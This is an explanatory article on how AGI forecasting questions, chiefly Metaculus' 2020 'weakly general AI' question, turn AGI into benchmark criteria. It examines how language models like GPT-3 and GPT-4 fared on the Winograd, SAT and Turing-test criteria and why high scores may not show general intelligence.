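# AGI forecasting questions nearly satisfied by systems few would call AGI

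## How a forecasting question turns "AGI" into a test

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly human breadth of ability, unlike a program that only plays chess or only translates text. The field has not agreed on a more precise definition. Journalists writing about when AGI will arrive often quote forecasting platforms, which are websites that combine many people's probabilities for a future event into one figure. In *Less Noise, More Truth*, Metaculus, one such platform, describes its question on the arrival of AGI as one of its most cited.

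A forecasting platform cannot fairly score predictions about AGI if forecasters understand the term differently, so someone has to write down in advance what would count. This step, called operationalization, replaces a vague concept with conditions that anyone can check. It is hard to do for AGI because people disagree about how capable a system must be to qualify.

### What people mean by AGI

OpenAI defines AGI in its Charter (2018) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a high bar, and it is hard to check because OpenAI does not say there how to measure "most" or whether physical work such as plumbing counts.

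Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher, uses a much lower standard for AGI. In an undated note, he calls GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" because it does at least as well as a typical well-educated teenager on almost any short intellectual task. He grants that the label needs several qualifications and calls the term "AGI" itself "essentially ambiguous".

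A third approach is to name some tests. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a question from January 2020, says that AGI is rather difficult to define precisely. For the purposes of the question, it defines AGI as a single system that can pass a short list of tests, each easy for a typical college-educated person.

A system can meet one of these definitions and fail another. GPT-4 meets Matuschak's but not OpenAI's, because it could not have done most of the world's jobs unsupervised. A future system might do most paid work better than the staff it replaced, but write in a way that reveals it as a machine within a minute of conversation. It would meet the Charter's definition but fail any checklist that requires passing for a human in a chat, as the 2020 checklist does. So "AGI by 2030" can be true under one definition and false under another,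 even if everyone agrees about what the machines can do.

### Forecasts, bets and prices

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started Metaculus. Its users state probabilities rather than bet, and they can revise their forecasts as often as they like. They receive a score when the question resolves, meaning that the platform declares the answer. Some tournaments offer prizes, but users mostly compete for places on leaderboards.

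The scoring has to discourage exaggeration, so Metaculus uses *proper* scoring rules, under which a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting what she believes. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example of a rule that is not proper, in which her score is the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. If she believes that an event has an 80% chance and reports 80%, her expected score is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If she reports 100%, her expected score rises to 0.8, so she does better by exaggerating.

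On real-money prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, traders buy shares that pay a fixed sum, say one dollar, if an event happens and nothing if it does not. A trader who thinks the event has a 60% chance will buy a share at 50 cents, since she expects to make 10 cents on it, and purchases like hers push the price up. The price at which buying and selling balance roughly reflects the probability that traders, weighted by their money, assign to the event.

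Manifold, which three founders started in December 2021, works in the same way but with play money. It also differs in that anyone can open a market on anything, and whoever opens a market decides how it resolves. Manifold says in an undated FAQ that it will generally not overrule a creator outside exceptional circumstances. A bet on a distant event locks up the stake for years, which is a problem for AGI markets. To reduce this problem, Manifold lends traders back 2% of their outstanding bets every day, according to the same FAQ.

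### How a date question works

A forecaster answers "Will AGI arrive before 2030?" with a single probability, but on Metaculus she answers "When will AGI arrive?" with a probability distribution over a range of dates. She can combine up to five component curves if, for instance, she expects AGI either very soon or not for decades. If the range has an open end, she can also put some probability beyond it.

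Metaculus then combines the curves. It keeps only each person's latest forecast, orders these from oldest to newest, and gives newer ones more weight. The median of the combined curve is the date that the event is equally likely to fall before or after. Newspapers quote this date, called the community median.

One extreme forecast has little effect on a median. In an example from Metaculus, three people put the chance of an event at 80%, 60% and 20%, and the community figure is the median, 60%. If the lowest forecast had been 1%, the median would still be 60%, but the average would have dropped from about 53% to 47%.

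Metaculus has given recent forecasts more weight, using weights proportional to e^√n, where n is a forecaster's place in the queue and the oldest forecast has n = 1. With about 1,600 forecasts standing, the newest fifty or so carry half of the total weight, so a headline count of 1,600 forecasters overstates how many people influence the combined forecast much in a given week. The weighting is needed because old forecasts can stand for years. By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast after its owner has not updated it for a tenth of the question's lifetime, which is eighteen years for a question that runs from 2020 to 2200.

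The 2020 question, later titled Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), had 1,581 forecasters and a median date of 14 October 2026 in a snapshot from the winter of 2024–25. The forecasters thought the event about as likely as not to happen by then, which is different from predicting that it would happen that month. They gave a one-in-four chance to a date before September 2025 and another one-in-four chance to a date after 8 May 2029, so the distribution stretched much further after the median than before it. They gave a 1.8% chance to dates after the question's upper bound in January 2200.

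Metaculus reports that events to which its community gives a 70% chance happen roughly 70% of the time. That record is evidence of skill, but it comes from questions that have already resolved, and those lean towards elections, epidemics and other matters that are over within a few years. A question about the first AGI will have only one outcome, which can't show whether 70% was a good forecast.

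### Why the wording decides

Forecasters on Metaculus predict whether and when a set of written conditions, called the resolution criteria, will be met. Metaculus likens these criteria to a legal contract. They define what everyone is forecasting and how the administrators will settle the question, and they override any conflicting background text on the question page. If two careful readers can interpret the criteria differently, one of them will get a bad score through no fault of her own.

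The platform once asked when a fusion reactor would reach "ignition". The criteria did not define the word precisely, and researchers use it differently depending on the fusion method and on what they count as energy going in and coming out. The administrators could not settle the question, so they scored nobody. "General intelligence" is a much less precise term than "ignition", which is at least a technical term in physics.

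Metaculus strongly discourages changing a question's text once forecasting has begun, because existing forecasts refer to the old version. A question written in 2020 therefore keeps the tests that seemed sensible in 2020, regardless of what people have since learned about them. Its author had to guess, before seeing the machines, which tests only a generally intelligent machine could pass.

The Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* concerns a stricter Metaculus question, also from 2020. Its creator worries that a rigid model, unable to develop truly novel capabilities for itself, might still meet every condition. The market resolves when the Metaculus question does, based on whether the creator then feels comfortable calling the system that met the conditions AGI.

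A question can instead keep the concept and let a person judge whether it has been met. James, writing for Manifold's three founders at the site's launch, argued for this approach. He compared forecasters who insist on objective criteria to the drunk who searches under the streetlight because that is where he can see, since they end up asking narrow questions. He also acknowledged that a creator may judge dishonestly, or honestly but in a way that the traders think is wrong, and that the traders have no recourse.

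The writer of an AGI forecasting question has to choose which of two problems to risk. Precise conditions can be settled but may not capture what "AGI" means, while loose ones keep the meaning but invite disputes about whether they have been met.

### Three ways to settle an AGI question

Most AGI questions define their test in one of three ways. The 2020 question uses a checklist. One system must pass for human in conversation, solve commonsense puzzles, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old Atari game. Each item can be checked, and the hope is that only a system with general ability could pass them all. The question's author acknowledged on Metaculus that the list set "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than another question on the site.

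That other question rested on a single demanding test, in which a machine had to match humans under adversarial conditions. The familiar form is the adversarial Turing test, in which judges converse with a machine and with people and are told to expose the machine. The test is broad because the judges can ask about anything, so a developer cannot train for a known set of items. Its practical drawback is that somebody has to organise it, recruit good judges and persuade a developer to enter.

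The remaining method is to rely on someone's judgement, whether through a vote of experts, a ruling by the question's creator or a company's announcement. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* was to resolve YES if "industry experts" agreed that it had happened. One commenter was interested in betting but refused on those terms, saying that industry experts are biased. The complaint is fair, and the market's description also did not specify which experts had to agree, or how many.

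In practice, questions combine these devices. Even with the 2020 checklist, its author and two AI experts he chose would vote if people disputed whether a system had met it.

### Three ways a test can mislead

Every one of these questions leans on tests somewhere, and researchers have names for the main ways in which a test score can deceive.

The first is saturation, the point at which the best systems score so high that the test no longer separates them. If newspaper editors took a spelling test for ten-year-olds, nearly all of them would get full marks. Those marks would be accurate but wouldn't help identify the best editor.

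Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. A pupil who finds last year's exam online may score 95% without knowing the subject if the teacher sets the same exam again. Language models are trained on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, where old exams and their answer keys are easy to find, so contamination is a concern with almost any published test.

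Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability people take it to measure. A written driving exam measures knowledge of the rules of the road fairly well, but it is a bad measure of whether someone can park. Even if the questions are sound and nobody cheated, it would be a mistake to conclude from a pass that someone can drive.

The last of these problems is the most troublesome for AGI questions. An examiner can write harder items when a test saturates and new ones when it leaks, but neither will show that the test measures general intelligence.

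From 2020 onward, thoughtful people wrote down conditions that they expected a machine to meet only once it was something like generally intelligent. Language models later met most of those conditions or came close, but most observers still said that AGI had not arrived. The conditions may have been poor measures of AGI, or they may have been reasonable and people raised the standard after machines met it. Meanwhile, thousands of forecasters had been predicting when the conditions would be met, and readers had been treating those dates as forecasts of AGI.

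## The 2020 Metaculus question on "weakly general AI"

Metaculus opened its checklist question, number 3479, on 18 January 2020. A stricter question about "general AI" followed in August 2020, and people often call the two the weak and strong AGI questions. Metaculus lists the weak question's author only as "Anthony", presumably its co-founder Anthony Aguirre. By October 2025 the weak question had about 1,700 forecasters and 565 comments.

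The question's text opens with expert surveys. In one of them, half of the AI researchers thought "high level machine intelligence" at least as likely as not by 2040, while a fifth did not expect it to become that likely until 2100 or later. Metaculus hoped its users' forecasts would narrow that spread. The criteria further down describe a much less capable system than the first few paragraphs would lead a reader to expect, since the surveys covered roughly a machine that can do most human jobs.

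### The four criteria

To count, a single system has to be able to do all of these things:

- reliably pass a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize";
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as the Winogrande data set or a comparable one on which people score 90% or more;
- reach the 75th percentile of that year's students on the full mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015 to 2020, working only from images of the pages, and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
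- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

The author wanted a definition tied to "established benchmarks for various capabilities". He did not explain why he chose each benchmark, but it is not hard to work out what each would have shown in January 2020.

The Loebner Prize was a contest that ran Turing tests on chatbots, with a silver medal for any that fooled half the judges. *On the Loebner Silver Prize, a Turing test*, an essay from May 2023, reports that each judge in the 2018 finals questioned one bot and one human per round, for 25 minutes. The judges could follow up on a weak answer, and the essay notes that the Loebner test is the only one of the question's four tests with an opponent. The organisers dropped the judges in 2019 and then ended the contest,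 so when the question opened in 2020, it referred to a format last used in 2018.

A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that people resolve with everyday knowledge. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy, but if "small" replaces "big", it means the suitcase. Grammar doesn't determine the answer, so a machine needs to know something about trophies and suitcases, or at least behave as if it did. Programs can sometimes guess right from which words tend to occur together, which is presumably why the question's author wanted a "robust" version. Winogrande, a large set of such puzzles from 2019, excludes many that word associations would give away.

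The SAT is an American college admissions exam, and in 2016 the 75th percentile in mathematics was a score of 600 out of 800. The use of page images makes the task harder, because the exam has graphs and geometry figures and the leading language models of January 2020 could take in only text. The limit on SAT exams in the training data would stop a system from passing by memory, although its developers could train it on any other mathematics problems that were "arguably distinct". The author's claim that a typical college-educated person would find every task easy is overstated for this one, since about three-quarters of the students who take the exam score lower.

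In *Montezuma's Revenge*, from 1984, the player explores an underground maze to collect keys and treasure. Points are scarce, so a program that learns by repeating whatever earned it points has almost nothing to learn from at the start. The game therefore tests whether a system can explore and plan, and the 100-hour limit tests whether it can learn at something like a person's pace. Game-playing programs around 2020 typically needed far more than 100 hours of practice.

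### One system, not four

In January 2020, a developer would naturally have built a specialist program for each task. With a good enough chatbot, Winograd solver, exam solver and game player, she could have put all four behind one interface and claimed to meet every requirement. The question's author ruled this out by requiring a "single unified software system". To count as unified, the system must be able to, for example, "explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or Winograd schema question", or report its progress and identify objects while it plays, so a program that only outputs joystick moves would fail however well it played.

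He added that he meant the clause to exclude sub-systems "cobbled together" for the listed tasks, not really to add a test of introspection. A system could apparently satisfy the clause with an explanation that sounds right but does not describe how it reached its answer.

The question tests for *general* intelligence mainly by requiring a single system to pass all four tests. The exam, the pronoun puzzles and the video game are each narrow, so only the conversation test would require much generality on its own. Colbourn (2026), who put the chance of AGI within the year at 10% in *AI Risk timelines*, defended the Metaculus checklist in the comments by arguing that a system that passed four such different tests without special training for them would be able to do many other things too.

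A commenter replied that the text doesn't ban special training. Developers often *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further on examples of a particular task. Someone could fine-tune a large language model on SAT mathematics, Winogrande puzzles and *Montezuma's Revenge*. This would produce one network that used the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) for everything, with no separate part for playing games. It could also talk about its exam answers and its play, so it would pass the author's test of unity. But it might be no better at anything else, and perhaps worse, because fine-tuning on one task can damage a model's performance on dissimilar ones. Colbourn accepted the point but observed that nobody seemed to have built such a system, though it looked feasible.

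The commenter has the better reading of the text. The closest it comes to banning task-specific training is the author's phrase "a single system applicable to many problems". A strict judge could use that phrase to demand a task not on the list, such as a chemistry exam or a different Atari game, but the author did not name any such task or set a pass mark for one. The phrase addresses the easy shortcut of 2020, which was to join four programs together, but not the possibility of training one model specifically for each of the four tasks. The Atari criterion has a similar gap, since a developer could train a system on very similar games first and start counting the 100 hours afterwards.

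In his note on GPT-4, Matuschak did not treat special training as disqualifying. He was "pretty confident" that a specially fine-tuned version could pass the first three criteria, and he saw the model's speed as the main obstacle to the Atari game. Traders on Manifold's "weak AGI" market disagreed about how much the unification clause mattered. One bet NO because of the clause and the game, while another called unification "somewhat subjective".

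### Who decides, and on what evidence

The question on weakly general AI can resolve if someone demonstrates a system that meets the criteria, or if the developers of an existing system make a "confident credible statement" that it can meet them. The question's author and two experts he chooses vote on disputed cases.

The developers' route means that nobody has to run all four tests in public, despite the word "tested" in the title. A company could announce that its model would pass, and the question would resolve if nobody contested the claim. This was also the only realistic way to satisfy the limit on SAT exams, since outsiders cannot count the exams in a company's training data. But it relies on the word of a party with an interest in the answer, and the author did not define "credible".

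The strong question, whose text appears in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, can be resolved in the same two ways as the weak question, and in a third. Its author and two experts can resolve it by their own judgement, without waiting for a demonstration, a developer's claim or a dispute. On the weak question, they have a role only once someone contests a particular system. The weak question would therefore stay open if a capable system existed but nobody tried it on the Atari game and its developers never mentioned the subject. This could easily happen, because an AI company has little commercial reason to test its product on a video game from 1984.

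The resolution date is the day the system and its capabilities first became public, even if the judging comes later. If a company describes a model in March and the voters accept it in November, the question resolves to March, and forecasts made over the summer were about an event that had already happened. The text gives no rule for successive versions of a model. If one version passed the exam in spring and an updated version finished the game in autumn, someone would have to decide whether they were the same system.

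### How the wording changed

The original title referred to the date of "the first Artificial General Intelligence system". At some point between the spring of 2022 and January 2023, Metaculus changed this to "the first weakly general AI system". Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the full text of the Metaculus page as it stood in March 2023. By then Metaculus had also changed the definition, so that the four criteria defined an "AI system" instead of "an artificial general intelligence", and had removed the author's remarks on the difficulty of defining AGI and on his lower bar. The criteria themselves were the same, including the limit of fewer than ten SAT exams, as were the unified-system clause and the routes to resolution.

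The text doesn't record who made these changes or why. One likely reason is that the site had two questions about the arrival of AGI, with different standards, and needed to tell them apart. But it had had both questions since August 2020, so this doesn't explain the timing. In the spring of 2022, new language models drew attention to the question, and the number of forecasters rose by about a quarter in a month. A misleading title does more harm when many of its readers are newcomers, and perhaps someone at Metaculus had this in mind.

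The new title left the conditions unchanged, but a later edit changed what forecasters were predicting by removing the limit on SAT exams. People arguing about the question online were still citing the limit in 2024, but it is missing from a copy of the page from February 2026. It is unclear who removed it or why. The limit was impractical. One commenter on Manifold guessed that every current language model had seen SAT questions and that nobody would exclude them "just to satisfy some Metaculus criteria". If Metaculus had applied the limit literally, the question might never have resolved, however good at mathematics the models became.

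But removing the limit also removed the checklist's only explicit guard against contamination. The exam still has to date from about 2015 to 2020, so developers have had years to train on it, deliberately or not. The edit could also hurt forecasters who had read the old text correctly. Someone who chose a late date because they thought no developer would bother to meet the limit could get a bad score under the new text.

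### Readers who went by the title

Forecasters noticed the gap between the title and the criteria within months. In a 2020 forum discussion, one pointed out that the criteria were quite different from what people normally mean by AGI, and that it was unclear how many forecasters had read them closely. Another suspected that most Metaculus users were used to checking how a question's conditions differed from its intent. He thought the Atari game mattered a good deal, and that without it the question would be far from AGI.

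People other than regular users also read the forecast. One writer cited it as the date by which machines would be better than humans at all relevant tasks. When someone asked how that followed from the criteria, the writer agreed that the criteria did not include this, but had thought the term "AGI" implied it. In the spring of 2022, a forum post announced that Metaculus had moved its date for the first AGI several years earlier, and mentioned the doubts about the criteria only in a footnote. A commenter warned that the question asked about one system doing four tasks that AI had already almost solved, and that such a system would not be enough to automate all human work.

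Forecasters, like readers, can mistake the question for one about AGI as they understand it. If only some do, the community median mixes predictions about AGI with predictions about the four tests, and nobody can separate the two using the combined curve.

The new title made one misreading less likely but encouraged another. After researchers at Microsoft wrote in 2023 that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI, one forum user wondered why people were still forecasting weak AGI, since sparks ought to be more than enough for "weak". The Manifold market on "weak AGI" by the end of 2025 invited the same misreading, because its creator linked to the Metaculus question and quoted its date but did not adopt its criteria. He wrote that he basically expected AI to reach weak AGI, but was betting NO because he doubted that the industry experts, whose agreement he required, would recognise it.

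## The commonsense and exam criteria

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, posted that AI had met three of the weak question's four criteria, with only the Atari game left. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. The SAT claim holds up fairly well, but the Winograd claim does not, because GPT-3 scored just below 90% on the original schemas and much lower on WinoGrande, the harder set that the question names.

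### A pronoun that seemed to need commonsense

The computer scientist Terry Winograd used this sentence in his 1972 doctoral thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, or the demonstrators if "advocated" replaces "feared". As with the trophy and the suitcase, grammar does not determine what the pronoun refers to. Readers seem to know that fear of violence is a reason to refuse a permit, and that demonstrators are more likely than city councils to call for violence.

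Hector Levesque, another computer scientist, proposed in 2010 that pairs like this could replace the Turing test. He thought they would be trivial to mark and hard to game. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) lists the rules he set to block shortcuts. One rule excludes a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant, since pills cannot be pregnant. Another excludes a sentence about a racecar that passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in text.

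The test uses only one sentence from each pair, picked at random. A crude rule such as "choose the nearer noun" is right for one sentence and wrong for the other, so on average it scores 50%, the same as guessing. People score around 95%.

At the only contest held, in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58% on a set of similar pronoun problems. The weak question links to an older Metaculus question about the best score in a later round, *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema AI* (Anthony, 2018). The community forecast was about 89%. The later round never took place, and Metaculus resolved the older question as ambiguous in December 2020.

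Outside the contest, programs improved quickly. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan and his co-authors reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences by fine-tuning a language model, and later that year another team reached 90.1%. A criterion based on these original schemas would already have been out of date when the weak question opened in January 2020.

### How WinoGrande removes easy questions

In *WinoGrande* (2019), Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues reported the 90.1% but doubted that it showed commonsense, so they built a much larger set of questions to find out. They paid crowd workers to write about 38,000 pairs of sentences with a blank in place of the pronoun. About 53,000 individual questions passed a check by other workers.

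People who write puzzles in bulk fall into habits without noticing. In one pair of sentences, William can climb only beginner walls while Jason climbs advanced ones because "he" is very weak in one version and very strong in the other. A program can match the unflattering word to the unflattering description without knowing anything about climbing. This pattern is hard to catch by looking for telltale words because it lies in the structure of the sentence.

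The researchers therefore used RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to find such patterns. They had it convert each question into a list of numbers, then trained 64 very simple classifiers to predict the answers from those numbers. Each classifier was trained on a random 10,000 questions and tested on the rest. If the classifiers got a question right at least 75% of the time, it was a candidate for removal. The researchers removed up to 500 of the most predictable questions, trained new classifiers on what remained, and repeated this until fewer than 500 questions met that threshold.

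This left 12,282 of about 44,000 questions. In one of them, Robert woke up at nine and Samuel at six, so "he" had less time to get ready for school.

People scored 94.0% on the filtered questions, though this is the majority vote of three crowd workers per question, not a typical person's score. The best model, a fine-tuned RoBERTa, scored 79.1% after training on about 41,000 questions, including those filtered out as too easy. When trained on only the 9,248 filtered training questions, it did no better than chance. A shortage of examples does not explain this, because training on about 10,000 questions from the unfiltered set was enough for 74.7%. Most of the model's ability on the task seems to have come from the easy questions, which supports the suspicion that it had learned patterns in how people write such puzzles.

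Kocijan and colleagues found that word association still solves some questions in WinoGrande's filtered set. One asks whether the man with anxiety or the man with bipolar disorder had "terrible nerves", and another asks whether round tables or square tablecloths "were square". The filter also often removes only one sentence of a twin pair, and without both, a crude rule is no longer guaranteed to fail half the time. By Kocijan and colleagues' count, 56% of the remaining questions have no twin, while Sakaguchi and colleagues put the share at about a third.

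### Whether GPT-3 met the criterion

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3 in May 2020 and tested it without fine-tuning, giving it no worked examples, one, or several. On the original schemas, the easier version of the test, it scored 88.3%, 89.7% and 88.6% respectively. The one-example score corresponds to 245 correct answers out of 273, one fewer than 90% requires. On WinoGrande its best score was 77.7%, more than 12 points below 90% and slightly worse than the fine-tuned RoBERTa of the year before.

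The table below adds fine-tuned systems from the survey by Kocijan and colleagues and later general-purpose models from *WinoWhat* (2025), which presents a paraphrased version of WinoGrande.

| Date | System | Type | Original schemas | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | RoBERTa | fine-tuned for the task | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 (best score on each test) | general-purpose | 89.7% | 77.7% |
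| 2020 | UnifiedQA | fine-tuned for the task | – | 89.4% |
| February 2021 | UNICORN | fine-tuned for the task | – | 91.3% |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | general-purpose | – | 87.5% |
| 2023 | Llama 2 (largest version) | general-purpose | – | 80.2% |
| 2024 | Gemma 2 (27B) | general-purpose | – | 83.7% |
| | People | | about 95% | 94.0% |

UNICORN, a language model fine-tuned on WinoGrande and other commonsense tests, was the first system in the table to score above 90% on WinoGrande. It met that criterion about a year after the question opened, but it was too specialized to satisfy the unified-system clause.

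No general-purpose model in the table, including GPT-4, reached 90%. It is unclear which general-purpose model first did so, or when. GPT-4 still had the highest score of any such model in *WinoWhat*'s short list of recent results, from March 2025, but that list omits most of the leading models of the time.

GPT-3's near miss on the original schemas also depended on how the researchers posed the questions. They replaced the pronoun with each candidate noun and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the rest of the sentence, so GPT-3 never had to state an answer. On another version, which asks whether the pronoun refers to a given noun, it scored 80.1%.

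Contamination could also explain part of that drop. The original schemas had been on the web for years, while the test questions in the yes-or-no version came from a previously unreleased collection. Brown and colleagues found some of the original schemas in GPT-3's training data, but judged the effect on its score small. The two versions differ in both format and content, so we can't tell from the scores alone which mattered more.

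*A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) tested several OpenAI models on 570 Winograd questions without worked examples. One of the earlier models scored 52%, barely above guessing. The best, a version of GPT-3.5, scored 66%, but only 59% when a relative clause was added to the sentences. A reader who took the word "robust" in the forecasting question seriously would find it hard to count these results as a pass.

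WinoGrande has a contamination problem too. Its makers keep the test answers private, so researchers commonly report scores on the 1,267 validation questions, whose answers are public. The criterion does not specify which set counts. A model's web training data may include the validation answers, so 91% on that set is weaker evidence than 91% on the private one.

### Why high scores did not show commonsense

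Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who helped develop the Winograd challenge, co-wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. The paper concludes that the challenge achieved two of its aims, since people found the questions easy and anyone could mark the answers, but that it failed as a test of commonsense.

The designers' main explanation is that they had confused the task with one method of doing it. People seem to use knowledge about permits and violence to work out who "they" refers to, so the designers assumed a machine would have to as well. Language models instead learned enough patterns from enormous amounts of text to choose the right noun. This may have involved something like the knowledge people use, but the score doesn't show whether it did.

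Other researchers found that simple word associations also solve 37 of the designers' own 273 sentences. In one, a tree has crashed through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired, and people talk about repairing roofs far more often than trees. But these sentences account for little of the success. A program that solved all 37 and guessed the rest would score about 57%. A program that reached 90% had to get at least 209 of the other 236 right, so it must have picked up much more than obvious word pairs.

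In a 2021 study, Elazar and colleagues changed the form of the task, the training and the scoring to remove likely sources of inflated results, and the performance of existing models dropped significantly. Kocijan and colleagues point out that the study covered fine-tuned systems, so it is weaker evidence about a model such as GPT-4, which reached 87.5% from a handful of examples.

Even a system that passed the Winograd schema test fairly would have demonstrated only part of commonsense. The schemas draw on physical and social knowledge, but only one involves reasoning about what somebody knows about another person's beliefs, and they hardly touch on crafts or farming. Davis wrote most of them, at about three an hour, and the rules excluded many promising ideas, so the collection was far from a representative sample of what people know.

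The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in February 2011 that he expected engineers to find clever ways to solve this one type of puzzle without making progress on understanding language. Another researcher, Charles Ortiz, suggested in 2013 that systems should also explain their choices. The designers decided against it because they saw no clear way to grade an explanation.

The weak question's unified-system clause mentions such explanations and poses the same difficulty. When Kocijan and colleagues wrote their survey, systems that chose the right noun often could not even pick the right explanation from a list. Current chatbots readily produce plausible explanations, but a judge would still have to decide what makes one good enough.

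The paper argues that a high score on the test does not establish commonsense, which applies to any model because it concerns the test itself. The paper also claims that the systems of the time lacked reliable commonsense, but this rests on failures of models such as GPT-3, so applying it to the models of 2026 would require new evidence.

### The SAT result

The SAT criterion's bar, the 75th percentile, is a score of about 600. Achiam, Adler and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Technical Report*, give GPT-4 a score of 700, at about the 89th percentile. GPT-3.5, its predecessor, got 590, at about the 70th. The criterion therefore fell between these two models, if OpenAI's test counts. (gentic.news' *The Threshold of Weak AGI* reports "a 75% score on the SAT", which mixes up the criterion's percentile with GPT-4's result.)

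OpenAI's test was slightly easier than the one in the question, which allows only images of the exam pages. OpenAI gave GPT-4 the questions as text and added images only where a question needed them. These images made little difference to the score, since a version of GPT-4 without vision got 690, but that doesn't show how well GPT-4 would have read small exponents and fractions from page images.

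*Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly answered 47 of 54 mathematics questions (87%) on a practice SAT. But the practice test has the two-module format of the digital SAT, which came after the forecasting question's window of about 2015 to 2020. The paper also compares this 87% with "87.5%" for GPT-4, but that figure is 700 divided by 800, not the share of questions answered correctly.

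It is unclear whether anyone has published a score from page images alone. The question could resolve without one, since a credible statement from the developers would also count.

OpenAI also reported the two scores for different versions of GPT-4. The WinoGrande score is for the base model, which had only its initial training on text, and the SAT score is for a version trained further. A strict judge could ask for both scores from the same version.

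### What the training-data limit had ruled out

OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's training data, so outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4, which scored 700, met the old limit of fewer than ten SAT exams in that data. OpenAI searched the data for the test questions and found 7% of them, which would be about four on a 58-question exam. GPT-4 scored 710 with those questions included and 700 without them, and OpenAI published 700 as its result.

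This check makes it unlikely that GPT-4 passed by remembering the answers to that exam, but it gives almost no information about how many other SAT exams the model had seen. The College Board, which runs the SAT, uses similar types of questions every year, so a student who has worked through a hundred old exams will do better on the next one even if no question repeats. The old limit guarded against this kind of practice, which a check for overlap with a single exam cannot do.

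*Brain in a Vat* (2023) argues that GPT-4 did best on exams with plentiful training material, such as the SAT. It reports that GPT-4 solved only about 20% of the mathematics problems in a set from India's engineering entrance exam. This is at best weak evidence that practice mattered, because the Indian exam is also much harder for people.

The choice of years may also have helped GPT-4. *GPT takes the SAT* (2024) reports that GPT-4's scaled score on the mathematics sections rose steadily across exam years from the 2008 baseline, especially after the SAT changed format. The paper concludes that the exam had become less rigorous, but GPT-4 may also have seen more material in the newer format. Either way, most of the years that the question allows use the new format.

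GPT-4 had not changed, but once the limit was gone, its March 2023 result satisfied every part of the criterion except the requirement to use page images.

GPT-4 scored 100 points above the SAT threshold, and no later model can exceed the threshold by more than 200, because the scale ends at 800. The leading models of 2026 would very likely score at least 700, but the exam's maximum is too low to measure how much better at mathematics they have become. On WinoGrande, a perfect score is only ten percentage points above the threshold. Some of its questions are so badly written that careful people disagree with the answer key, so a model that scored 99% might have learned the key's mistakes.

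## The conversation criterion

The weak question requires a system that can reliably pass a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver ...". No program won that prize before the contest ended. In his February 2026 post, Mollick still listed this criterion among the three that AI had met, crediting GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025. The main evidence is an experiment in which people who chatted with GPT-4.5 and a person side by side usually picked GPT-4.5 as the human. Whether that is enough depends on what kind of test the Loebner Prize used, and the organisers changed the test a good deal over the years.

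### What the Loebner Prize was

Hugh Loebner launched the Loebner Prize in 1990, and the first contest took place in 1991. According to the University of Exeter's *Loebner Prize*, a page about the 2011 contest, the most human-like program won a bronze medal and $4,000. The silver medal came with $25,000, and the gold came with $100,000 and was for a machine whose responses nobody could distinguish from a person's. The organisers awarded a bronze every year, however poor the entries, but never a silver or a gold.

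To win silver, a program must fool half the judges. A perfect imitator would do about that well, because judges who cannot tell a program from a person will be wrong half the time.

With a small panel, luck matters a lot. The 2018 finals had four judges, so a perfect imitator would have fooled at least two, enough for silver, in only about 69% of contests. A much worse program, which judges caught 70% of the time, would still have won silver in about a third. The word "reliably" in the criterion presumably means that a single medal, which could be luck, isn't enough.

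The first contest was easier for the programs than Turing's game because the organisers restricted the topic and tenor of the conversations. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, by one of the contest's referees, calls these two rules "quite problematic". The organisers later dropped the limits on topic.

The 2008 Loebner Prize finals used five-minute paired conversations, the length examined in *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel-paired imitation game*. The winner, a program called Elbot, needed to convince six of the 12 judges to win the silver prize but convinced only three, as TechNewsWorld's *AI Program Texts Its Way to Turing Test Award* reports.

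By 2018 each conversation lasted 25 minutes. Programs first had to pass a selection round of 20 fixed questions with no follow-ups. A chatbot called Mitsuku won that year. The May 2023 essay *On the Loebner Silver Prize, a Turing test* concludes from the transcripts that Mitsuku was nowhere close to winning silver.

### A test that nobody holds

Once the contest had ended, questions about the medal had no clear answer. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) opened in September and drew five forecasters, whose median date was July 2031. Metaculus resolved it as ambiguous about a month after it opened.

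The weak question avoided this problem because it requires a test "of the type" that would win the medal, so a test run by someone else can count. But someone then has to decide which features of the contest the test must share. For example, the contest allowed five minutes for a conversation in 2008 and 25 in 2018, the last time it had judges before the question opened.

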